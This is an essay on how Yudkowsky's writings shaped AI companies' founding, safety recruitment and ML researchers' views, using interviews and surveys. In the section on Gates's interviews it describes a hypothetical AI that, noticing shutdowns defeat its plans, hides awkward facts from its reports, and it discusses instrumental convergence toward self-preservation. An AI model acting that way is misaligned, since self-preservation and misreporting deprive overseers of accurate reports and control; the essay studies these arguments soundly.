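Yudkowsky doesn't appear in that part of the Times account, which draws on interviews with more than 80 people. But Altman wrote in a February 2023 post that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI", words that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in their book. Altman also credited him in the post with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and suggested that this could one day earn him a Nobel Peace Prize, according to a press article that a blog reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology*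 (2023).

The article's writer thought Altman might be trolling. Yudkowsky wants AGI stopped, so Altman may have exaggerated to annoy him when he said Yudkowsky did more than anyone to bring it about. Altman's statement about OpenAI's founding is harder to dismiss, because he was there, the claim is specific, and he had no obvious reason to share the credit with a critic. It is also compatible with the reporters' version, since Yudkowsky could have contributed to both Musk's fear of AI and Altman's interest in it without attending the dinner.

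But Altman did not say who "many of us" were, or which text, talk or conversation had influenced them. Although his post is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced some of the people who started OpenAI, it is weak evidence that the Sequences turned programmers into founders.

### Anthropic's founders and the companies' staff

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which he thought was making the organisation too commercial. He and other researchers went to the board to try to have Altman removed, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls. *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, also attributes the split to belief, because Amodei and his co-founders took the chance of AI devastating civilisation very seriously. In her account, he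 saw Altman's lack of candour as a danger to humanity and not just normal executive behaviour.

Yudkowsky had been making that case about AI for years, but the reporting doesn't establish that his readers founded Anthropic. Metz and colleagues connect Amodei with effective altruism, and an effective altruist could have picked up the argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from friends or from colleagues at OpenAI.

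The evidence about employees is better, but still limited. In the profile that DT Next carried, the Times reporter wrote that he routinely meets staff of top AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that HPMOR inspired their choice of career. He added that some young rationalists had gone to MIRI and others had taken jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Google. He gave no names or numbers, and didn't say whether these employees build models or test them for danger. Still, he covers the industry, so "routinely" suggests more than a handful of people.

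Chief executives' views on extinction risk point the same way. An EA Forum post, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned of human extinction, while most of their counterparts at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia dismiss or play down the idea. The post concludes that the founders' fears are probably genuine, since they voiced them in private and long before they had anything to sell. If so, the companies that set out to build AGI were led by people who had accepted the argument that it was dangerous, though they could have learned it from each other rather than from rationalist writings.

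Other builders know the argument well and reject it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they answered critics who say that their company will help destroy the world. They replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they could find no standard text for the AI safety community but thought Yudkowsky was its central figure. As the title suggests, they object that the case for doom can't be falsified.

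### Emmett Shear's broomstick

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and appears as a minor character in HPMOR. Altman returned within days, after investors pressured the board and employees threatened to leave with him.

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* identified the passage near the end of the novel in which Gryffindor's new Seeker, Emmett Shear, falls off a possibly malfunctioning broomstick in his second game, disrupting the school's Quidditch schedule. Yudkowsky gave such cameos to people who had made fan art of the book, or whose friends had. Shear described his as a birthday gift. He said he had read the instalments as they came out and reread the novel in 2022.

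On a podcast he said that he accepted Yudkowsky's argument about AI risk, "the chain and the logic", but was much less certain of the conclusion. He put the chance of doom at between 5 and 50 per cent and called this range his "bid-ask spread", a trader's term for the gap between buying and selling prices.

Shear's case shows how far the novel's readership extended. When OpenAI's board needed a new chief at a few days' notice, it picked someone who had followed the Harry Potter serial chapter by chapter and could discuss Yudkowsky's views on extinction. But the case is almost no evidence that the novel drew people into AI. Shear was running an internet company years before the first chapter appeared, and he got the OpenAI job as an experienced executive. 404 Media suggested that the choice "makes sense" given his agreement with Yudkowsky. That may be right, given how worried some board members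 were about AI, but it is a guess about the board's motives. Shear was also in charge for only a few days, so he had little chance to speed OpenAI up or slow it down.

### Did the writings speed up AI?

Critics of the AI safety movement say that it helped start the race it now deplores. Salon (2024) cites Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind who fears that the race to AGI could soon cause human extinction. The magazine accuses him of sparking and fuelling that race "through his wallet", though Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later investment rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

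The belief that only trustworthy people should control AGI also tends to produce new companies, because those who hold it rarely agree on whom to trust. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with DeepMind, and Amodei helped found Anthropic because he didn't trust Altman with OpenAI. Each company then needed better models than its rivals to attract staff and investors, and one that refused to compete would soon have had no influence over how the others behaved.

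One objection is that these people would have been drawn to AI anyway, since the companies bidding for AI researchers didn't need a blog to see that neural networks were worth money. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it, but Hinton held an auction instead. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Microsoft dropped out twice. Metz and colleagues report that Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while the price was still rising, and Google won. For three people and their method, that was almost twenty times what Thiel had invested in DeepMind two years earlier.

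This is a strong reply for the years after 2012. It is weaker for 2010, before there was much commercial interest, and it leaves open what would have happened with language models. In 2022 Bill Gates told Altman over dinner that he doubted such models could work and would stay sceptical until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. If Gates had such doubts when Microsoft had already put billions into OpenAI, other rich companies might have waited years before paying for models on that scale. But researchers at Google and elsewhere already thought the technology could lead to AGI, and one of them would presumably have persuaded their company eventually.

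*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an EA Forum essay, imagines the world without Yudkowsky's influence. In that world, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Hinton's breakthrough still happens, but companies start buying chips for AI years later than they did in reality. Language models grow out of machine translation and become a dull product of cloud computing companies, which see no reason to pay for training on human preferences, and nobody talks about catastrophe. Then the companies discover how capable larger models are, and by 2027 they have caught up with the real world, with almost no safety research to draw on.

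The essay therefore accepts that Yudkowsky's circle sped things up, but disputes that this was bad. Its writer admits that "none of this is evidence". The story also relies on a convenient accident unrelated to Yudkowsky. During the pandemic, production problems and antitrust pressure lead ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and other chip companies, so chips are plentiful just when AI developers want them. Without this accident, AI development might have remained delayed, and people worried about AI would have had several more years to think.

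The writings and the people around them probably caused the first AGI companies to be founded earlier and had a large influence on who ran them. Nobody has a good way to measure how much earlier. A few months would be a modest harm to weigh against the benefit of a field of safety research, but five years would be a substantial one.

### How Yudkowsky and Hassabis see it now

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they regard their institute's part in the DeepMind introduction and in Altman's decision with "ambivalence or regret". They say that by the time today's companies appeared, MIRI's warnings were the ones "you needed to dismiss" to work on building such machines. This suggests that the founders knew Yudkowsky's views and went ahead anyway, while Altman says Yudkowsky got them interested. The two accounts could both be true of the same person in different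 years.

OpenAI upset him most. He said in 2023 that he cried alone late at night after its creation. Two years later he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that on the day it launched he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this", according to Big Think. He considers OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but he told the Times that none of this makes a difference and that the law should shut down all the companies.

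Hassabis, who is still building AI, said at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He thought that in ten years people would realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He also said that AGI was coming in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He was worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation quick enough to keep up.

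Sixteen years earlier, Hassabis had gone to a Singularity Summit to raise money for DeepMind, whose founders thought they could manage the risk of AGI by building it themselves. When they sold the company, they insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and put AGI under an independent board. Turner's resignation over the Pentagon deal suggests that such conditions can have little effect later. Hassabis now concedes that having worried people in charge has not been enough to keep the race slow. That doesn't prove founding DeepMind was a mistake, since others might have started the same race.

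### Which side are safety staff on?

It is hard to count how many readers went into building AI and how many went into making it safer, because members of safety teams work to reduce the dangers of AI at companies that are developing more powerful systems.

Some of the work is both alignment and capabilities research. Leike's method of training on people's choices is alignment research because it makes a model do more of what people intend, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. Turner used steering vectors, a tool from his safety research, to try to raise Gemini's benchmark scores, which was capabilities work.

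People, like methods, are hard to sort into capabilities and safety. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built its most famous models. Yet when he left in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as the last influential leader there known to question Altman's push to deploy AI fast. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, then left OpenAI, partly over safety, to run a company that builds competing models.

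The totals can depend heavily on the rule used to classify people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 former readers work in AI. Twenty-five do alignment research at universities and charities, 25 are on safety teams at AI companies, and 50 build models at those companies. Suppose also that 10 of the people on safety teams do work that improves the product, and that 20 of the builders took the job because they hoped to make AI safer.

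| Rule for sorting people | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | 50 | 50 |
| Employer | 25 | 75 |
| Effect of the work (some count twice) | 50 | 60 |
| Motive | 70 | 30 |

Between 25 and 70 of the same hundred people count as being on the alignment side, depending on how they are classified. Classifying by motive counts the most people, but it is the hardest rule to check because nearly everyone at these companies can say that they want AI to go well. Classifying by employer is easy, but it doesn't distinguish someone who looks for deception in a model from someone who makes the model more capable. The effect of the work matters most, but outsiders often can't see it.

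None of the rules accounts for the possibility that someone else would have done the same work. In an EA Forum discussion, *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant pointed to advances in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Another replied that companies have a commercial reason to do such work, so the safety movement may not have made much difference to it. The same reasoning applies to the people who build AI, because a company that had not hired one reader of HPMOR would have hired another good engineer.

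The disagreement also affects how people are counted in practice. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI's staff high weights for the good its advisers expected them to do. Under the rule Yudkowsky applies to the companies, the same people would count as losses.

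## How the writings stood with established researchers

Turner, Soares and most of the people who answered LessWrong's early surveys met Yudkowsky's ideas as students or young programmers. The writings had much less success with established ML researchers, who already had a field and a reputation in it. Some had never come across the writings, and others knew the arguments and thought they were wrong. A few may have disliked the people making the arguments so much that they avoided the whole subject, including work they might otherwise have enjoyed. This last group would be the clearest loss the writings could have caused, but its members are also the hardest to identify.

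### What 97 researchers had heard of

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to Gates's *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading ML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. In the first eleven interviews, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the researchers had answered a cold email and were paid to talk on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

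This is a better sample for the purpose than Open Philanthropy's, because nobody picked these people for caring about AI risk. The group was young, with an average age of about 31, and included 38 PhD students but only 15 professors of any rank.

Seventy-six per cent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. The second figure is more useful, since many researchers take "AI safety" to mean fairness or self-driving cars. Neither figure measures how many had read Yudkowsky, because a researcher could have learned about alignment from Stuart Russell's book or from a colleague. But the majority who hadn't heard of AI alignment are unlikely to have spent much time on LessWrong.

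Gates then put the argument to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company and is told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so a very capable system may do something its designers didn't intend, which could be dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those had not heard of alignment before. Gates also asked them to imagine that the same AI notices its plans fail whenever people shut it down, and so leaves awkward facts out of its reports. Fifty-five of 91 people accepted this second argument.

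These counts are generous, because anyone who called an argument valid at any point was counted as agreeing with it, even if they also raised objections. Still, many researchers who had never encountered the literature were willing to accept its main argument within an hour. Most of the objections required no familiarity with Yudkowsky and were ones an engineer might raise about any new product: developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, testing would catch it, or nobody would give a machine such a badly designed goal.

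Far fewer wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 people who answered Gates's question about working on alignment, 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested. The share would probably have been lower if Gates had asked everyone, since Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would want a specific research question or some incentive. Others had their own research priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

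Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. People may have exaggerated a little to please a friendly interviewer, but the interview took only an hour on Zoom, far less time than reading the Sequences.

### What they preferred to read

After the interviews, Gates ran a small pilot study with Collin Burns, then a doctoral student in machine learning. They published it in December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave short readings and talks about AI risk to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at the big ML conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

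Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* ranked highest. Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 about recruiting academics, was by then a professor at Berkeley. An essay by Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, also did well. Bowman had written it for fellow language researchers and addressed their likely doubts directly. Effective altruists tend to admire the pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, but these ranked lowest. In general, the researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to anything philosophical.

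Gates and Burns did not test anything by Yudkowsky, so their study can't show what ML researchers would have thought of the Sequences. The low ratings for Cotra and Carlsmith suggest that researchers might have disliked the Sequences too, since both writers argue for much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky in a more conventional style. But the sample was tiny, at 28 people. The study also can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text, because the pieces by ML researchers were also more technical. Separating them would require showing researchers the same essay under two different names.

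### Concern without the vocabulary

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring knowledge of Yudkowsky's own ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

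Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew the terms that safety researchers use when they discuss those risks:

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
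| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Turner tried to prove a version of this in theorems about power. Twenty-one per cent knew the term well or fairly well, though Field's summary gives this as the share who had "heard of" it. At least 37 per cent knew a little about it.

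Yudkowsky coined the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", which Turner had picked up within about a year of finding HPMOR. It is the survey's closest thing to a test of who had read Yudkowsky. By that test very few respondents had, though someone could have read a dozen of his essays without coming across the phrase.

Researchers' concern about AI exceeded their familiarity with the vocabulary, which suggests that they can come to worry about AI without reading Yudkowsky. It also suggests that the idea of instrumental convergence had spread more widely than the term. Fifty-one per cent agreed with a statement close to it, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

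Some of the concern was shallow, though. Forty-three per cent also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the risks deserve some attention but less than they get. Forty-two per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that has probably become much less common since.

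Field thinks that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better tended to be less inclined to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. The sample also included safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, and their answers alone could have produced some of the correlation.

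Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, among them a piece by Russell, an alarming scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents found Russell the most convincing, but no group's opinions changed enough to rule out chance. If scepticism came mostly from ignorance, one would expect slightly more change, although people can't learn much from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read. Many respondents had also dropped out by then, and only 87 of the 111 reached the last third of the survey.

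Self-selection probably skewed the survey toward researchers sympathetic to AI safety. Nine out of ten people ignored the email, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Researchers who strongly disliked the subject could easily delete the email.

### Why some dismissed it

Marius Hobbhahn heard many of the objections in person while talking to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety during his master's and PhD in Tübingen. He described the conversations in October 2022 in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*. Most of the academics were more open than he had expected. Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He thought they might have too much invested in their own research, or might have seen too many waves of AI hype.

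The most common complaint about the literature was its form. The Sequences, for example, are several hundred blog posts. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take a blog post seriously when he sent them one, but did take a paper seriously, even one that had not been peer reviewed. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a stronger reason from Hobbhahn. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is as long as three years anywhere else.

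The need to publish quickly is a reasonable defence for skipping peer review when someone is testing this year's models. It doesn't work so well for Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, when a three-month delay would have made very little difference. It also doesn't justify not writing a paper at all.

Researchers also objected that the writings lacked experiments. One of Field's respondents complained that one reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In a reply Field quotes, Steinhardt distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI safety. Engineers start from failures in present systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers consider the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Yudkowsky could only take the second approach in 2008, because there was no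 machine on which to test his worries. But that also left readers with no way to test his conclusions, so an experimental scientist could fairly object.

Krueger thought the arguments themselves were sometimes at fault. LessWrong users had endorsed claims such as "AIs will be rational agents", which depend on unstated assumptions. Established researchers saw this and concluded that these users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are extremely confident. Krueger only partly shared their contempt. He thought many of the arguments rested on important intuitions and that careful technical work could rescue them.

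Established researchers who admit to dismissing the subject because of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction are harder to find. His fan fiction and lack of degrees make him easy to mock, but neither Gates nor Field asked what people thought of him, so the evidence is anecdotal. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an EA Forum post, describes how its writer used to watch the AI safety scene from a distance with slight distaste and thought Yudkowsky seemed "pretty crazy". The writer changed their mind after a closer look, mainly because so few people turned out to be working on the problem. Yudkowsky's fan fiction doesn't make his arguments worse, and anyone who preferred a professor could get a similar argument from Bostrom or Russell.

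Other researchers disliked being recruited. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn similarly thought that his attempts to convert people could feel to them like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Starting with human extinction also made them less likely to take him seriously. He did better when he only explained why some people worried about AI, or started from a technical problem. Yudkowsky openly planned to make people rationalists first and recruit them afterwards, but he designed that plan for an audience other than established researchers.

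### The economist and the roboticist

The complaint about vocabulary is really about how insiders treat people who think in other terms. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, made it at length on Twitter. As a graduate student he had become interested in alignment, read through what he called a weird, jargon-filled literature, and worked with Russell on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In this model, a robot tries to help a person without knowing their goals, which it has to infer from what they do. He meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems, but he said the rationalists he met treated it as a supposed solution and spent their time explaining why it failed.

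Hadfield-Menell also described an economist who published a theoretical alignment paper of the form "if x, then y" and posted about it on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said everyone attacked the economist because x wasn't true, and no one discussed whether y followed. The economist asked him what the point of it was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He couldn't check the story about the economist because Hadfield-Menell wouldn't name the economist, and he thought LessWrong was unusually good at separating "if x, then y" from a claim that x is true. He counted more than 100 posts and 500 comments about the robot model on the site, and had spent over 50 hours on the model himself. He said people criticised it as a solution because Russell had promoted it as one. Hadfield-Menell had never come to LessWrong to correct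 them.

Habryka is right that this was not neglect. But Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to many of these people in person, and Lawrence Chan, another researcher from Russell's laboratory, confirmed that he had heard the explanation several times and never wrote it up. Hadfield-Menell stayed in alignment research but kept his distance from LessWrong. If the story about the economist is accurate, the economist is a rare example of someone who took up the subject and then left the field altogether because its enthusiasts put him off.

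### Sonia Joseph

Sonia Joseph was 14 when she first read HPMOR. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) described her as an ambitious Indian American who felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. She loved the book, read it four times in her teens, and said it "very much appeals to smart outsiders". She looked up Yudkowsky's other writing and became interested in rationalism, then in effective altruism.

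Her story up to this point is much like Turner's, but it happened earlier. She then moved to the San Francisco area for a career in AI and met the community in person. One rationalist man introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait" ("rat" is short for "rationalist"). When she was 22, people encouraged her to have dinner with a start-up founder of about 40 because he was close to Peter Thiel. She says he followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

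Joseph had heard stories of sexual misconduct by prominent men, but when she asked about them, her peers treated the misconduct as a minor flaw compared with the danger from AI. She later dated an AI researcher in the same circles. She accuses him of sexual misconduct towards her, and she reported him to the police in San Francisco. She says some people then questioned her mental health to discredit her. At her request, the magazine did not name the man. She eventually moved to Canada.

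Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed eight women in or near these circles, and five alleged sexual assault or misconduct. One said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, she lost job offers and invitations to speak. LessWrong users objected that the article left out dates and didn't mention that rationalist groups had since banned some of the men. A woman who does alignment research wrote that nothing like this had ever happened to her. Another woman in AI, who said she had experienced abuse in these communities, had been visiting LessWrong to read Neel Nanda's research. She wrote that the reaction to the article was so painful that she no longer wanted to visit, and that this is how women get driven out of AI.

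One commenter pointed out that women could have a worse time in the rationalist community even if its men behaved no worse than others. Suppose one man in a hundred harasses women. A community of 1,000 people that is 90 per cent male has nine such men and 100 women, while one of the same size with equal numbers of men and women has five such men and 500 women. The first community has nine times as many harassers per woman. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey were men. The arithmetic doesn't excuse anyone who dismissed a complaint, and Joseph's account is as much about those people as about the men themselves.

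Joseph left the community but stayed in AI. Her website lists a research job at Meta and doctoral work at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. She studies what happens inside networks that process images and video, and Nanda co-authored one of her 2025 NeurIPS papers. Mila's *Sonia Joseph* page lists a recent paper on how such networks represent physics, which is meant to help make robots safe.

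Others made sacrifices because they believed the argument. Qiaochu Yuan, now a former rationalist, was a mathematics PhD student at Berkeley when he started spending time with rationalists in 2013. He was the kind of recruit Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009. Once Yuan took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out of his PhD, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends.

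Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* partly blames the Sequences for such disappointments. It reads them as implicitly promising that anyone who learns to think better can become brilliant and happy and join a small elite that shapes the future. Readers who believed this at 19 were likely to feel let down later. The article adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult and has kept away from most of the community-building.

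### Why surveys miss these losses

A survey of people in AI safety would count Joseph as a success for HPMOR, because she read the novel young, works on interpretability and publishes at the top conferences. It would miss the harm unless someone asked her why she left California. Hadfield-Menell's economist would not appear in the survey, because he has no reason to be on a list of alignment researchers or to fill in a LessWrong questionnaire. Even though Open Philanthropy's respondents had stayed in the field, they were more negative about rationalist influences than about other influences.

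Researchers could find people who had been put off but still worked in ML by taking a random sample of conference authors, as Gates did. They would have to ask each person whether they had read Yudkowsky or met his followers, and whether this had made them more or less willing to work on the subject. They would also need far more than 97 people. If one ML researcher in 50 had been put off, a sample of 97 would contain two on average and would have a 14 per cent chance of containing none.

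Even one in 50 ML researchers is a lot of people compared with the alignment field, because ML is much bigger. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* guessed in 2023 that about 100,000 ML researchers were working on capabilities and 300 on alignment. One in 50 of the larger group is 2,000 people. Most of them would never have gone into alignment anyway, but if one in ten would have, the loss is 200 researchers, equal to two thirds of the field at the time.

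## Whether the recruits made up for weak standing

A loss of 200 researchers means little until it stands beside the number of people the writings brought in. Both can go into one comparison:

researchers gained = N × s × (1 − c)

researchers lost = M × d

N is the number of people in the field, s is the share of them for whom the writings were important, and c is the chance that one of those people would have joined without the writings. M is the number of established ML researchers, and d is how much the writings lowered the average chance that one of those researchers would take up the subject.

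Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 500 people, the writings were important to a fifth of them (s = 0.2), and half of that fifth would have come anyway (c = 0.5). The gain is 500 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 50 researchers. If there are 10,000 established researchers, a d of only 0.5 per cent, or one researcher in 200, cancels that gain (10,000 × 0.005 = 50). An effect of that size is too small to notice by talking to people at conferences.

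The table shows the gain minus the loss for other values of c and d, with everything else the same.

| | d = 0.1% | d = 0.5% | d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | +70 | +30 | −20 |
| c = 0.5 | +40 | 0 | −50 |
| c = 0.8 | +10 | −30 | −80 |

The choice of M matters as much. The loss of 200 came from a d of 0.2 per cent and an M of 100,000, which is roughly everyone working in machine learning, including students and engineers who had little or no career when they first heard about AI risk. With an M of 10,000, the same d gives a loss of 20, so whoever does the calculation can largely determine the result by deciding who counts as established.

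There is an upper limit on d, though, because the writings can only put off people who would otherwise have moved into alignment. If 1 per cent of established researchers would have done so, d can't be more than 1 per cent, and a d of 0.5 per cent would mean the writings drove away half of them. In Gates's interviews, about a quarter of those who answered the question were potentially interested in alignment work, so the limit could be well above 1 per cent. But expressing potential interest on a Zoom call takes far less commitment than dropping one's research programme.

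### What anyone has measured

N is the best known of the five quantities. Technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical matters. One can estimate M from conference author lists after defining "established".

A 2023 survey gives a direct but rough measurement of s. Bergal (2026) describes it in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Her team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) surveyed 329 people, much as Rose and Zabel had done in 2020. In answer to an open-ended question about the four biggest influences on their careers, 37 people (11 per cent) named Yudkowsky's writing. University groups led with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 and effective altruism conferences with 12. LessWrong got 4 per cent and Scott Alexander's writing 3.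 Some people may have named more than one of these, so the percentages can't simply be added together.

With s at 0.11, the gain in the example falls from 50 to about 28. But 0.11 may be too low for the writings. Bergal's team found some of its respondents through organisations that run such programmes, which would favour the programmes. The answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, long after Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, and counting only a person's top four influences is a strict test of importance. The respondents also included policy staff and people early in their careers, so the figure isn't really the share of alignment researchers.

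The other two quantities are guesses. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people whether something else would have had a similar effect if one of their main influences had been missing, but its published results include no such figure for Yudkowsky. Nobody seems to have tried to measure d.

### Who would have come anyway?

Neel Nanda's history shows how hard it is to estimate c, even for one person. In the account he gave Bergal, he read HPMOR at 14 and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, the summer camp, and at Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group. He then had the call with 80,000 Hours, but still nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm, before deciding to spend a year on three AI safety internships. After that he took a job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him, and from then on he thought it "pretty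 overdetermined" that he would stay in the field.

Without the novel, Neel Nanda might never have heard of the camp, and without the call he might be trading bonds. If each step was necessary, the field would have one researcher fewer without any one of the novel, the camp, the student group or the careers service. Crediting each of them with a researcher and adding up the credit would count Nanda four times, so the gains from different influences can't be added together. A low c for the novel also doesn't mean that it could have produced an alignment researcher by itself.

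Ryan Kidd, who helps run the mentoring programme MATS, also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but he didn't expect human-level AI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. During a physics PhD in Queensland he helped organise the university's effective altruism group, and his worries moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to AI. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Kidd ranked the group first, the book second, a workshop in Berkeley third and HPMOR fourth. That suggests a higher c than Nanda's. But Kidd also credits HPMOR with the idea of "heroic responsibility", roughly that people are responsible for how things turn out, not only for doing their own part. Someone without that idea might have skipped the group's meetings, though neither Kidd nor anyone else can know.

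When someone read the writings probably matters more than these personal details. A student in 2009 who didn't find Yudkowsky had few other ways to hear a detailed case for AI risk. By 2015 there was at least one good substitute, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Someone handed it to Marius Hobbhahn in his first week of university, and he took a machine learning degree to prepare for safety work and later founded Apollo Research. A student in 2026 has heard about the risk on the news. So c was probably low for the first readers and has risen since.

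Applicants now also compete for limited places. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made around 120 offers. If a reader of HPMOR gets one of those places, somebody else doesn't, and the field gains only the difference between their contributions. The formula counts the reader as a whole additional researcher, which was closer to the truth in 2012, when hardly anyone was waiting for a place.

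### What a head count leaves out

The formula counts a new graduate and a professor equally, though employers value them differently. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that safety organisations were turning away promising juniors because they had too few senior people to supervise them. When an established researcher stays away, the field therefore also loses some of the students they would have trained. If one established researcher is worth four newcomers, the d that cancels a gain of 50 drops from 0.5 to about 0.13 per cent. Four is another invented number, and it may be too high. The same interviews found that safety organisations rely mainly on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a colleague they trust, so a senior outsider might have struggled to get in too.

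Young recruits also take time to become researchers. Hobbhahn began safety research seven years after he got the book. A 20-year-old who read the Sequences in 2010 and needed eight years to become a researcher would have done eight years of work by 2026, half as much as an established researcher who switched in 2010. The delay has shrunk for at least some recruits. A commenter on Bergal's post has often seen people do useful work less than a year after getting involved, even some university students.

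The formula either ignores the recruits who went to build AI or, worse, counts them as gains. The same discussion includes an argument for not worrying much about them. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress even though half the recruits went into capabilities. A commenter from MATS said that about eight of its alumni go into safety jobs for every one who goes into capabilities.

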